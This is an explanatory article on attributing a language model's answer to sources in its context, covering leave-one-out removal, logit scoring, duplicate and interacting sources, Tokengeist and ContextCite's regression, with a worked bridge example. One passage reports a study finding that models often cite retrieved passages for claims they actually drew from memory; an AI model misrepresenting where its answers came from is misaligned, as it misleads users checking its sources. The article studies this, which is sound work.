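# Attributing a language model's answer to its context by removing sources and fitting regressions

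## The basic experiment: remove a source and score the answer again

People often give a language model material along with a question, such as search results, a contract, or the earlier turns of a conversation. This material is called the context. If the context contains twenty documents, a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the model relied on one of them, misread it, or ignored all twenty and answered from what it learned in training. Context attribution means trying to find out which parts of the context produced a given answer.

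One way to attribute an answer to its context is to delete part of the context, measure how probable the original answer still is, and repeat the measurement with other parts deleted. A regression on the results then gives each part a coefficient, which estimates its effect on the answer. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert and Lundberg, 2020) describes a wide class of such methods for machine learning models in general. It connects them to an everyday way of reasoning about causes, in which a person imagines the same situation with one thing missing. In its framework, anyone designing such a method has to choose how to remove a part, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarize the measurements as one number per part.

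### The probability of a fixed answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

The same computation can score an answer that already exists. Suppose the answer is "1932" and the model's vocabulary splits it into "193" and "2". After reading the context and the question, the model assigns "193" a probability of 0.96. With "193" in place, it assigns "2" a probability of 0.65. The probability of the whole answer is the product, about 0.62. For an answer R with tokens r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, a context C and a question Q, the rule is

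p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁).

Products of many numbers below one shrink quickly, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum is the log-probability of the answer.

Scoring a fixed answer takes less computation than generating a new one. To generate an answer, the model must run again for each token, because each token depends on the ones before it. When the whole answer is already known, a single pass gives the probability of every token in it. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026), a study of search systems that answer in prose, relies on this saving for its removal test. Scoring also detects changes that generating a new answer would hide. If deleting a source lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will probably still write "1932", and comparing the two written answers would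 show no effect.

### Sources, removal vectors and f(v)

The experimenter first cuts the context into d removable pieces, called sources. A source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word. A removal vector v then records which sources stay: it has one entry per source, 1 for kept and 0 for removed. With four sources, v = (1, 1, 0, 1) means that the model sees everything except the third. The text whose probability the experimenter measures is the target answer, and it never changes. This gives a function of v alone:

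f(v) = the probability of the target answer when the model sees the question and only the sources that v keeps.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) sets the problem up this way, and later work largely follows it, but the convention for coding the vector varies. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 for a piece that is switched off, so a reader who misses this will get the sign of every effect wrong.

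### Cause and support

An effect on f is a causal fact about the model and doesn't show that the source supports the answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named these two kinds of attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution means finding sources that support an answer, for instance because they contain the same words or logically imply it. It doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer. Contributive attribution means finding sources that caused the model to give the answer, so it holds only for that model. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source. An appendix extends the idea to sources in the context, by comparing the model's output with the output it would give if the source were missing.

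The two kinds of attribution give different results when the model misreads a source. Suppose a document states that work on a bridge began in 1928 and that the bridge opened four years later. When asked when the bridge opened, the model answers "1928". No source supports that answer, so a search for corroboration finds nothing. But deleting the document would make "1928" much less probable, so a contributive method would identify the document. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues observe, this helps in correcting the mistake, because a person checking the answer needs to see the misread passage.

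The opposite case is a source that supports an answer without having caused it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens when models cite their sources. They took questions with retrieved passages, replaced a value in the passages (typically a date) with a false one, and asked again. A model that switched to the false value had relied on the passages, while one that repeated the original value had relied on its memory. Across six open models, memory accounted for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those remembered claims still carried a citation. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when dates were moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible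 dates. Even the low figures show that a correct citation does not establish where an answer came from.

The causal reading is also limited because f(v) depends on the probability of one exact string. Worledge and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source leads the model to write "3,475,000 meters" instead, the probability of the original wording falls although the meaning has not changed. This is least of a problem for short answers with one natural form, such as a year.

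### An example with four sources

In an invented example, the question is when a certain bridge opened, and the target answer is "1932". The context has four sources. A and B give the date as 1932, C gives it as 1934, and D is about something else.

Probabilities are awkward to add and subtract because they cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. The example therefore uses the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. Let g(v) be the logit of f(v), and let A, B and C stand for the entries of the removal vector. In the example,

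g = −2 + 4·max(A, B) − 1.5·C.

The −2 is the answer's logit with no context. The term max(A, B) equals 1 if at least one of A and B is present, so a second copy of the date adds nothing. C lowers the logit by 1.5 whenever it is present. D does not appear in the formula because it has no effect.

| Sources the model sees | g | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| B, C, D | 0.5 | 0.62 |
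| A, C, D | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| A, B, D | 2 | 0.88 |
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| C, D | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| none | −2 | 0.12 |

With only C and D left, the answer is less probable than with no context at all, because C makes the model more likely to say 1934 and D doesn't offset that effect.

### The leave-one-out score

The simplest way to use f is to remove one source at a time. The leave-one-out score of source i is the fall in the answer's log-probability when that source alone goes missing. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write it as

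score(i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the source. The same difference in logits is g with everything present minus g with source i removed. A positive score means that the source made the answer more probable.

The idea is older than today's language models. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single words from film reviews and recorded how the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label changed. Some words had negative scores, meaning the classifier did better without them. One was "bonehead" in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

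The experiment requires one model run per source, plus one run with the full context as the baseline. Four documents therefore need only five runs, but treating each sentence as a source can require hundreds. The Wikipedia articles that Cohen-Wang and colleagues took from the question-answering dataset TyDi QA have 166 sentences on average, and the longest has 872. Faster approximations sacrifice some accuracy to use fewer runs or less computation per run.

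In the bridge example, the leave-one-out scores in logits are as follows.

| Source removed | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 − 2 | −1.5 |
| D | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |

The score for C is right. The scores for A and B correctly measure the effect of removing each source alone, but they are badly misleading as an account of the answer. Removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there, while removing both lowers the logit by 4, from 0.5 to −3.5. The two sources that produced the answer have the same score as D, which has nothing to do with bridges. The context raised the logit by 2.5, from −2 to 0.5, but the four scores add up to −1.5, as if the context had made "1932" less likely.

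Some uses of the score make this worse. *The Laws of Context Allocation* divides the fall in log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer, sets negative values to zero, and rescales the rest into shares of the total. In the bridge example, all four values would be zero, so there would be no total to divide into shares.

### Duplicates in real documents

Two sources can give the same date in real documents too. Reports restate their charts in prose, and financial filings repeat figures from one statement to the next. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched long documents from a standard benchmark for such copies. In 19.5% of the test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location that the benchmark lists as the evidence. In a larger pool of questions, 14 of the 26 about financial reports had a copy.

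They then ran the removal experiment on inputs that contained a copy. They covered the listed location, asked four models the question again, and graded the new answers, then repeated the test with every known copy covered. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct with only the listed location covered but became wrong with all the copies covered. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers, between 3.7% and 10.1%. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 questions per model. The percentages also apply only to questions whose input contains a duplicate, and most questions have none.

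According to Yuan and colleagues, removing one location shows whether that location was necessary, and removing every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read. The bridge formula has the same limitation because it treats A and B identically, so no choice of removals could reveal that the model had used A rather than B.

A score of zero can also mean that the model never needed the context. Removing all the sources at once helps distinguish this case from duplication. In the bridge example, the probability falls to 0.12 with no context, so the answer depends on the sources. If it had stayed near 0.62, the model could have answered from memory.

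A model may know a fact and still take it from the context, so an answer that stays probable after a source is removed did not necessarily come from memory. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could also produce with no context. When they edited the passages, the model followed the edited version in 191 of them. This is one reason removal did poorly at separating remembered claims from read ones in their tests. They measured the chance that a score ranks a remembered claim and a read claim in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Across the six models, leave-one-out scores reached 0.54 to 0.67, and removing the whole context reached 0.62 to 0.75. Removal measures how much the answer's probability depends on the text, which cannot identify a single origin for a fact available from both the text and the model's memory.

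### Two facts that are both needed

Duplicates make leave-one-out scores too small. Sources that work only in combination make them too large. Suppose the question is where the designer of the bridge was born. Source E names the designer, and source F gives that person's birthplace. Either one alone is useless for this question. Let

g = −2 + 4·E·F,

so that the logit rises by 4 only when both are present. With both sources g is 2, and the correct town has a probability of 0.88. Removing E brings g down to −2, which gives E a score of 4. Removing F does the same, so F scores 4 as well. The scores sum to 8. Removing both sources also brings g down to −2, so their total effect is 4, half of what the scores add up to.

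In the bridge example, A and B also have a joint effect of 4, but their leave-one-out scores sum to 0. Sources interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Leave-one-out scores cannot reveal interactions, because each measurement omits at most one source.

The experimenter therefore has to remove several sources together. Trying every pair would reveal the shared effects of A with B and of E with F, but it would fail if a third document also gave 1932. The number of pairs also grows quickly, and an article of 166 sentences has 13,695 of them. Trying every subset is possible for the bridge example, which has only 16 subsets, but d sources have 2ᵈ subsets, and at 166 sentences no computer could finish. The experimenter can instead measure f on a manageable sample of subsets and estimate the effects from those. If each source is dropped with probability one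 half, A and B will both be missing in about a quarter of the runs, so their shared effect will show up in the data.

### Where the method comes from

Estimating effects from a sample of removals is a regression problem, and researchers had solved versions of it before applying it to contexts. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction of a classifier. LIME deletes random sets of words from the input, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model with few non-zero weights that predicts the output from which words are present. The fit gives more weight to variants close to the original text. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that a particular weighting of the removals makes the regression return Shapley values, a way of dividing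 credit from game theory. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to training data instead of inputs. Its regression predicts how a trained model will behave on one chosen test case, using zeros and ones that record which examples the model was trained on. Each removal requires training a new model, and the researchers trained 300,000 image classifiers for one subset size. ContextCite applies the same kind of regression to the sources in a context, where each removal requires only one more run of an existing model.

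## Choosing the sources, the way of removing them and the quantity to measure

Before removing anything, the experimenter has to decide how finely to divide the context, how to remove each piece, and which quantity to measure. These choices can change the scores a great deal. In the bridge example, they can change a score from 0 to 4.

### The size of a source

Suppose the two duplicates, A and B, are sentences in the same document. If an experimenter treats the whole document as one source, both are removed together, so the document scores 4 even though each sentence scores 0 on its own. The document's score is more useful for explaining the answer.

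Large sources can also hide disagreement within them. Suppose the example has no B, and A and C, which give different dates, come from one document. The logit is 0.5 with A, C and D present and −2 with only D, so the document scores 2.5. Scored separately, A gets 4 and C gets −1.5, so the document's single score hides that C made "1932" less likely.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences as sources, but they also tried single words on DROP, a benchmark of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage. Word-level scores can be precise. For an answer that listed a 26-yard field goal, the word with the highest score was "26". But the fitted linear model predicted the effects of new removals less well than it did with sentences, although it still matched or beat the other methods in the comparison. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a statement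 may depend on many individual words, which doesn't suit a fit with few non-zero coefficients. They also suggest that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, so the effect of removing several words is less close to the sum of their separate effects. In "opened in 1932", for example, neither the verb nor the year alone is enough to answer when something opened. Both explanations are conjectures, and the benchmark may account for some of the gap, since the sentence-level results come from other datasets.

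Cutting sources into very small pieces can also create duplicates where a person would see only one piece of evidence. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) cut video and audio into one-second units. They hid the 20% of units with the highest leave-one-out scores. Compared with hiding the same number at random, this lowered the answer's log-probability by an extra 0.100 per token for audio but only 0.016 for video. They attribute the small video effect to neighbouring seconds that show much the same thing.

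Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) use sources of different sizes in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. They score sentences first, then split only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and score those. They split at most three sentences for summaries and just one for short question-answering passages. This reduces the number of runs, but a sentence that scores 0 because it has a duplicate is never split.

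### Deletion, placeholders and blocked attention

The simplest way to remove a source is to delete it and run the model on the remaining text. Deletion works with any model, but it can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Here "He" refers to Charlie, but if the middle sentence is deleted, "He" refers to John, and the last sentence becomes a claim about John that the original text did not make.

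A broken reference can change the scores in the bridge example too. Suppose A names the bridge and B continues "It opened in 1932". If the experimenter deletes A, the model may no longer connect B with the bridge. If so, the logit falls to −3.5, and A scores 4 instead of 0, while B still scores 0. A's score then combines the effect of losing its own statement with the effect of making B unclear. Using paragraphs as sources reduces the problem, because a paragraph usually contains the names its pronouns refer to.

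In HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions come with several short titled documents, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep a title as long as at least one of the document's sentences remains, so it is still clear what the remaining sentences are about. But the title is removed only when the last sentence is, so any effect it has will look like an interaction among the sentences, of the same form as max(A, B).

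Deletion also moves all later text closer to the start. A language model's output depends on token positions, so part of a score may come from this shift. If half the sentences are missing, the text can also read like disconnected notes, unlike most of the model's usual input, and that alone may make the answer less probable.

Replacing a source with a placeholder of the same length keeps the positions and time stamps of everything else the same. Yan and colleagues use black frames, silence, a black image or blank tokens. But a placeholder is still an input, and if the question is what happens in a clip, a black screen is a kind of evidence. Yan and colleagues' comparison with randomly chosen units helps because damage that any placeholder would cause cancels out.

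Text offers more choices of placeholder, such as a mask token or words written by another model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling gaps with BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. Generated words can also add a new claim, such as a different year.

It is also possible to leave the text alone and stop the model from reading part of it. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, tokens exchange information through attention: each token takes a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. With a switch χⱼ that is 1 for a kept token and 0 for a removed one, the result at position t is

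oₜ = Σⱼ χⱼ exp(aₜⱼ) uⱼ / Σⱼ χⱼ exp(aₜⱼ),

where uⱼ is the information at position j and aₜⱼ measures how relevant it is to position t. Setting χⱼ to 0 takes token j out of both sums, so the other weights still add up to 1. As Liaw and colleagues show, blocking a token this way in every layer is exactly equivalent to deleting it while the other tokens keep their positions. The proof is short: attention is the only step in which positions exchange information, so every remaining token ends up in the same state, layer by layer.

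Blocking therefore avoids both the shift and the placeholder. It is still a deletion, so it doesn't repair references, and "He" is still read as John. It also has to apply to all later tokens, not just those of the answer, because the blocked content could otherwise reach the answer through a later source. Blocking requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial systems don't have.

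### Probability, log-probability or logit

The same removal can look large on one scale and small on another. The table below uses natural logarithms and the formula for the bridge example. A negative number means the removal made the answer more probable.

| Removed | Still present | Fall in logit | Fall in log-probability | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C, D | 4 | 3.06 | 0.59 |
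| A and B | D | 4 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| C | A, B, D | −1.5 | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| C | D | −1.5 | −1.40 | −0.09 |

Removing A and B always lowers the logit by 4, because the formula adds C's effect to theirs. When C is present, the pair has a larger effect on the log-probability but a smaller one on the probability. Two experimenters with the same data could therefore disagree about whether C strengthens or weakens the effect of A and B. This happens because a probability can't fall below 0 and a log-probability can't rise above 0, so effects shrink near those limits. The logit has no limits, which also makes it suitable for a linear fit. In a real model, the effects may not add up on any scale.

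For long answers, log-probability and logit are almost the same because the probability of the whole answer is so low. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003.

Length matters more when the experimenter compares different answers, because a long answer has more tokens whose probability can fall. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, but this dilutes effects confined to a few tokens. If removing a source lowers the log-probability of a year in a 40-token answer by 4 and changes nothing else, the average falls by only 0.1. Within one answer, the division doesn't affect the ranking of sources, since it shrinks every score by the same factor. But it can change which sources pass a fixed cut-off, such as a minimum score of 0.5.

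Raw scores can differ greatly between answers. In the examples that Cohen-Wang and colleagues give for one 8-billion-parameter model, the top source scores 34.3 for a sentence in a news summary and 0.04 for a short answer about an Australian politician's party. Length may explain part of the difference, and the model may also have already known the politician's party.

### One statement or the whole answer

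An answer often contains several claims, along with phrases such as "According to the documents". If the experimenter scores the whole answer, a source can get credit for making that phrase more likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore allow the target to be any continuous stretch of the answer, from token i to token j. They measure

p(rᵢ, …, rⱼ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the stretch given the context, the question and the answer so far. Each run already produces a probability for every token, so one set of runs is enough to score every statement in the answer.

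Scoring sources for one statement doesn't guarantee that the scores are specific to that statement. Yan and colleagues tested this on questions with 15 passages and images from a long document. They hid the item with the highest leave-one-out score for one sentence of the answer. That sentence's log-probability per token fell by 0.404 more than when they hid a random item, but by only 0.286 more than the other sentences' did, so the hidden item had evidently been supporting those as well.

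### Models that return only text

Some commercial models return no probabilities, and others list only the few most likely tokens. With A and B removed, "1932" has a probability of 0.03 and could drop off such a list, just when its value is most informative.

One substitute is to ask the question many times and count how often the answer is "1932". This works for short answers, but rare ones need many samples. If the probability of "1932" is 0.03, a batch of 20 answers is more likely than not to contain no "1932", which gives an estimated probability of zero and a logit of minus infinity. Counting exact matches doesn't work for long answers, because the model will almost never repeat one word for word.

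Another substitute is to generate one new answer after each removal and measure how close it is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term "scalarizer" for any function that turns the model's output into a number for this purpose. Log-probability is one. They compare it with several that need only text:

- Cosine similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text.
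- BERTScore, which matches the individual tokens of the two answers by the similarity of their embeddings.
- BARTScore, the log-probability that a separate model assigns to the original answer when it receives the new one as input. A variant in the SHAP software library uses a summarization model and gives very similar results.
- The log-odds, from a model trained to judge entailment, that one answer implies the other.

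BERTScore's rankings of the sources came closest to log-probability's for news summaries and tied for closest with the SHAP variant's for questions about short passages. Neither could fully replace log-probability, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend wherever it is available because its rankings held up best across several measures. They also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners, who compared highlighted texts and chose the one that better explained how the model had written a summary. With one attribution algorithm, 54.5% chose BERTScore and 35.2% log-probability, and with another, 60.2% and 34.1%. The survey measured which explanation looked right to people, and that explanation can still be wrong about the model. The models in these experiments were small, with at most 20 billion parameters.

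Comparing written answers also misses any effect that leaves the wording unchanged. If the model always writes its most probable answer, all four leave-one-out scores in the bridge example are zero, even the one for C. When the answer changes to "1934", a similarity measure may rate the two answers as close because they differ by one digit. An entailment model is more likely to detect the contradiction.

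### Direct and total effects

When a method scores one statement in an answer, it keeps the answer's earlier text in place, which can hide where the statement came from. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context mentions a person's year of birth and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the passage with the birth year makes the first sentence less probable, but it may hardly change the probability of the second, because the model can still calculate the age from the "1990" in its own answer. The method might then find no source for the age, even though the age depends on the context.

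Suppose the answer about the bridge continues "It was 90 years old in 2022", and the target is "90". Assume that, regardless of the sources, the model writes "90" with probability 0.95 if its previous sentence gave 1932 and never writes it otherwise. If we hold the previous sentence fixed, removing A and B doesn't change the probability of "90", so their direct effect is zero. If the model writes both sentences afresh, the probability of "90" is 0.62 × 0.95 = 0.59 with all four sources and 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.03 without A and B. The difference of 0.56 is their total effect, which includes their effect through the previous sentence.

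In general, for a later statement S and an earlier text E,

p(S | C, Q) = Σ p(E | C, Q) × p(S | C, Q, E),

where the sum runs over every E that the model could have written. There are far too many to list, so estimating a total effect means generating many answers, which gives up the saving from scoring a fixed one. Scoring the whole answer would detect A and B, but it wouldn't show that "90" in particular depends on them.

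Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, approximate the indirect route by multiplying along it. Each piece of generated text receives shares of influence from everything before it, and the shares add up to 1. Say the sentence with "90" takes 0.9 from the previous sentence and 0.1 from D, and the previous sentence takes 0.5 each from A and B. Then A and B each contribute 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to "90", and D contributes 0.1. A method that counts only direct influence from the context would list D alone. If W is the table of all the shares, the sum over routes of every length is

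W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix.

This improved the measured faithfulness of existing attribution methods by up to 40% on average, in tests on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. However, Walker and Ewetz set negative influences to zero, because negative values multiplied along a path can flip sign and cancel. Source C, which made "1932" less likely, would therefore drop out of the attribution. The shares also always add up to 1, so the prompt receives full credit even for a statement that the model produced from memory.

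### Tracing a claim back through a conversation

Indirect routes are common when a model works as an agent, calling tools over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes a conversation in which an airline agent tells a customer, in turn 28, that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The agent had worked this out in turn 24 from the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and a booking record that a tool returned in turn 9, after a lookup that started from a user ID in turn 3. When Tang and colleagues applied an ordinary attribution method to the claim, turn 27 scored highest, although it confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance.

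Tokengeist repeats the attribution at each step backwards:

1. Split everything before the target into sentences, and score each sentence's influence on the target with any attribution method.
2. Give each turn the score of its best sentence, and keep the three best turns.
3. Stop at turns from the user or the system prompt. From a tool's result, go to the turn in which the agent called the tool. Treat any turn that the agent wrote as a new target, and return to step 1.
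4. Stop after eight links. At each turn, discard links that score less than 85% of the strongest one.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,970 statements from 685 conversations in two existing benchmarks, ConFETTI and TauBench. Each statement has a reference graph of the turns behind it. On average, the longest route from a statement to an original turn has 3.6 links in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench. The table gives averages over four models, with attention weights as the scores in step 1. "Origins found" is the share of the original turns the method reached. "Link F1" combines the share of the method's links that were correct with the share of reference links it found.

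| Benchmark and measure | Single attribution | With tool links added | Full Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI, link F1 | 38.4 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| ConFETTI, origins found | 33.7% | 52.0% | 91.9% |
| TauBench, link F1 | 18.8 | 30.4 | 52.5 |
| TauBench, origins found | 15.4% | 16.2% | 86.9% |

The middle column adds only the fixed rule that connects a tool's result to the call that produced it. On TauBench, this rule barely helps reach the origins, so nearly all of that gain comes from repeating the attribution.

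The gain also appears when the scores come from removing sources. Tang and colleagues used ContextCite for step 1, blocking attention to a random set of sentences in each of 64 runs per target. Link F1 rose from 38.1 to 65.8 on ConFETTI and from 17.1 to 48.6 on TauBench. The 64 runs were few for this purpose, since the median ConFETTI conversation has 77 sentences.

Tang and colleagues explain that single attribution fails when an origin is more than one link away because, once the agent has restated a fact, the model can use the restatement instead of the original. Single attribution also finds fewer origins that are further back in the conversation. On TauBench, it found 59.1% of origins that were one link and at most four turns away, 21.0% of those two or three links and at most four turns away, and 18.6% of those one link and ten or more turns away.

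These results are better evidence that the method finds the right turns than that it identifies causes. Language models wrote the reference graphs, people checked a small part of them, and the graphs record which turns contain the information behind a claim. A scorer that only compares the meaning of sentences, without looking inside any model, also improved, from finding 39.8% of origins on TauBench to finding 76.5%. GPT-4.1 wrote the TauBench conversations, while smaller open models did the attribution, so the scores describe how the smaller models depend on the text. To address this, Tang and colleagues had the smaller models rewrite the agent's turns. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of origins found on TauBench then rose from 31.3% to 89.3%, on the 398 statements whose reference path survived the rewriting.

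Treating a whole turn as the next target can also bring in irrelevant sources. If turn 24 had mentioned a baggage allowance, the search could have followed that too. Tokengeist finds a route from the customer's message to the refund claim, but it doesn't estimate how much less likely the claim would have been without the message. Measuring that total effect would require removing the message and rerunning the rest of the conversation, including the tool calls.

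## Fitting a regression to the removal results

In the bridge example, A and B each have a leave-one-out score of 0 because no run removes both. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, avoids this by removing many random combinations of sources. It then fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the language model's output from the removal vector. The formula is linear:

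ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

Here ĝ(v) is the predicted logit of the target answer, and vᵢ is source i's entry in the removal vector. The intercept b is the prediction for an empty context. The coefficient wᵢ is the amount source i adds to the prediction when present, and ContextCite uses this coefficient as the source's score.

### The procedure

ContextCite has five steps:

1. Divide the context into d sources, and choose the answer, or the part of it, to explain.
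2. Draw n removal vectors. For each one, flip a fair coin for every source to decide whether it stays.
3. Run the model once per vector and record f(v), the probability of the target answer.
4. Convert each probability to a logit, y.
5. Fit a LASSO, which is a linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, to the n pairs of vectors and logits. The coefficients are the scores.

The coin flips make all 2ᵈ subsets equally likely, so the model is almost never given anything close to the full context. With 98 sources, more than 95% of runs keep between 39 and 59 of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as an extension of LIME that weights all removals equally. Equal weighting works only if one linear formula fits reasonably well across the whole range of removals, which they found was often the case.

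Liu and colleagues, who compared their own method with ContextCite, describe the outcome as the change in the logit from its value with the full context. This gives the same scores, because subtracting one number from every outcome changes only the intercept.

### The bridge example by hand

The bridge example has only 16 subsets, so it doesn't need a random sample. The easiest method to begin with is ordinary least squares, which is regression without a penalty. It chooses the intercept and coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors.

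The table shows the eight subsets without D. Since D has no effect, the eight subsets with D have the same values.

| Sources present | Actual logit g | Fitted logit ĝ | g − ĝ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| A | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| A, B | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
| A, C | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| B, C | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

To find the coefficients, let zᵢ = vᵢ − 1/2, which is +1/2 when source i is present and −1/2 when it is missing. For any two different sources, the products of their z values add up to zero over the 16 subsets. Least squares can therefore estimate each coefficient on its own:

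wᵢ = Σ zᵢ y / Σ zᵢ².

Source i is present in eight subsets and missing from eight, so the numerator is half the sum of the logits with the source minus half the sum of the logits without it. That equals 4 times the difference between the two groups' means. The denominator is 16 × 1/4 = 4, so each coefficient is the mean logit with the source minus the mean logit without it.

For A, the mean with the source is (2 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 1.25, and the mean without it is (−2 + 2 − 3.5 + 0.5)/4 = −0.75. The same calculation applies to the other sources.

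| Source | Mean logit with it | Mean logit without it | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25 | −0.75 | 2 |
| B | 1.25 | −0.75 | 2 |
| C | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The mean of all the logits is 0.25. Each source is present half the time, so the sources contribute (2 + 2 − 1.5 + 0)/2 = 1.25 to that mean. The intercept has to make up the difference, 0.25 − 1.25 = −1, and the fitted formula is

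ĝ = −1 + 2A + 2B − 1.5C + 0D.

A and B now have clearly positive scores, and D still has none. The regression splits the duplicates' shared effect of 4 equally between them.

The formula is still off by 1 for every subset, too low when exactly one of A and B is present and too high when both or neither are. No other linear formula has a smaller total squared error, because each must add the same amount for the second copy of the date as for the first. For the full context, the formula predicts a logit of 1.5, or a probability of 0.82, when the true probability is 0.62. It correctly predicts that removing A and B together lowers the logit by 4, but it also predicts that removing A alone lowers the logit by 2, when it actually doesn't change.

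Sources E and F from the earlier example, which help only together, also get coefficients of 2 each. The formula's prediction is too high when exactly one of them is present and too low when both or neither are, the reverse of the pattern for A and B. Only these errors distinguish E and F from A and B, which are duplicates.

### Why the regression predicts logits

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit logits because a linear formula can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. In the bridge example, least squares on the probabilities themselves gives approximately

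0.35 + 0.34A + 0.34B − 0.22C.

With A and B present and C missing, this predicts a probability of 1.03, which is impossible. The logit formula gives a logit of 3 for the same subset, or a probability of 0.95, which is valid but still higher than the true value of 0.88.

However, logits magnify differences between very small probabilities. A fall from 0.001 to 0.000001 changes the logit by 6.9, about as much as a fall from 0.97 to 0.03. The model would almost never write the answer at either 0.001 or 0.000001, yet the difference between them counts as a large effect in the regression. A source can therefore get a high score mainly for its effect in runs where the answer was already very unlikely.

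### How the penalty works

The LASSO chooses b and w to minimize

(1/2n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − b − w·vⱼ)² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

The first part measures how badly the formula fits. For run j, yⱼ is the actual logit and b + w·vⱼ is the prediction, and the sum covers all n runs. The second part is the penalty, which is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. It excludes the intercept, b. If λ is 0, the result is ordinary least squares.

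With balanced removals like the 16 subsets, it is possible to work out exactly what the penalty does. Write ŵᵢ for the least-squares coefficient. The objective then splits into a constant plus one separate term per source:

(1/8)(wᵢ − ŵᵢ)² + λ|wᵢ|.

The factor of 1/8 is the 1/2 in the objective times 1/4, the variance of an entry that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Suppose ŵᵢ is positive. For positive wᵢ, the slope of this term is (wᵢ − ŵᵢ)/4 + λ, which is zero at wᵢ = ŵᵢ − 4λ. If ŵᵢ is less than 4λ, that point is below zero. The term then rises all the way from zero upwards, so the best choice is exactly zero. Negative coefficients behave the same way in reverse. The full rule is

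wᵢ = sign(ŵᵢ) × max(|ŵᵢ| − 4λ, 0).

Every coefficient moves towards zero by 4λ, and any that would cross zero stops there. A penalty on squared coefficients would shrink small coefficients without setting them to exactly zero, because its slope approaches zero as they do.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues always set λ to 0.01, which gives a shrinkage of 0.04. In the bridge example, this shrinks the coefficients of A and B from 2 to 1.96 and that of C from −1.5 to −1.46. The coefficient of D stays at 0.

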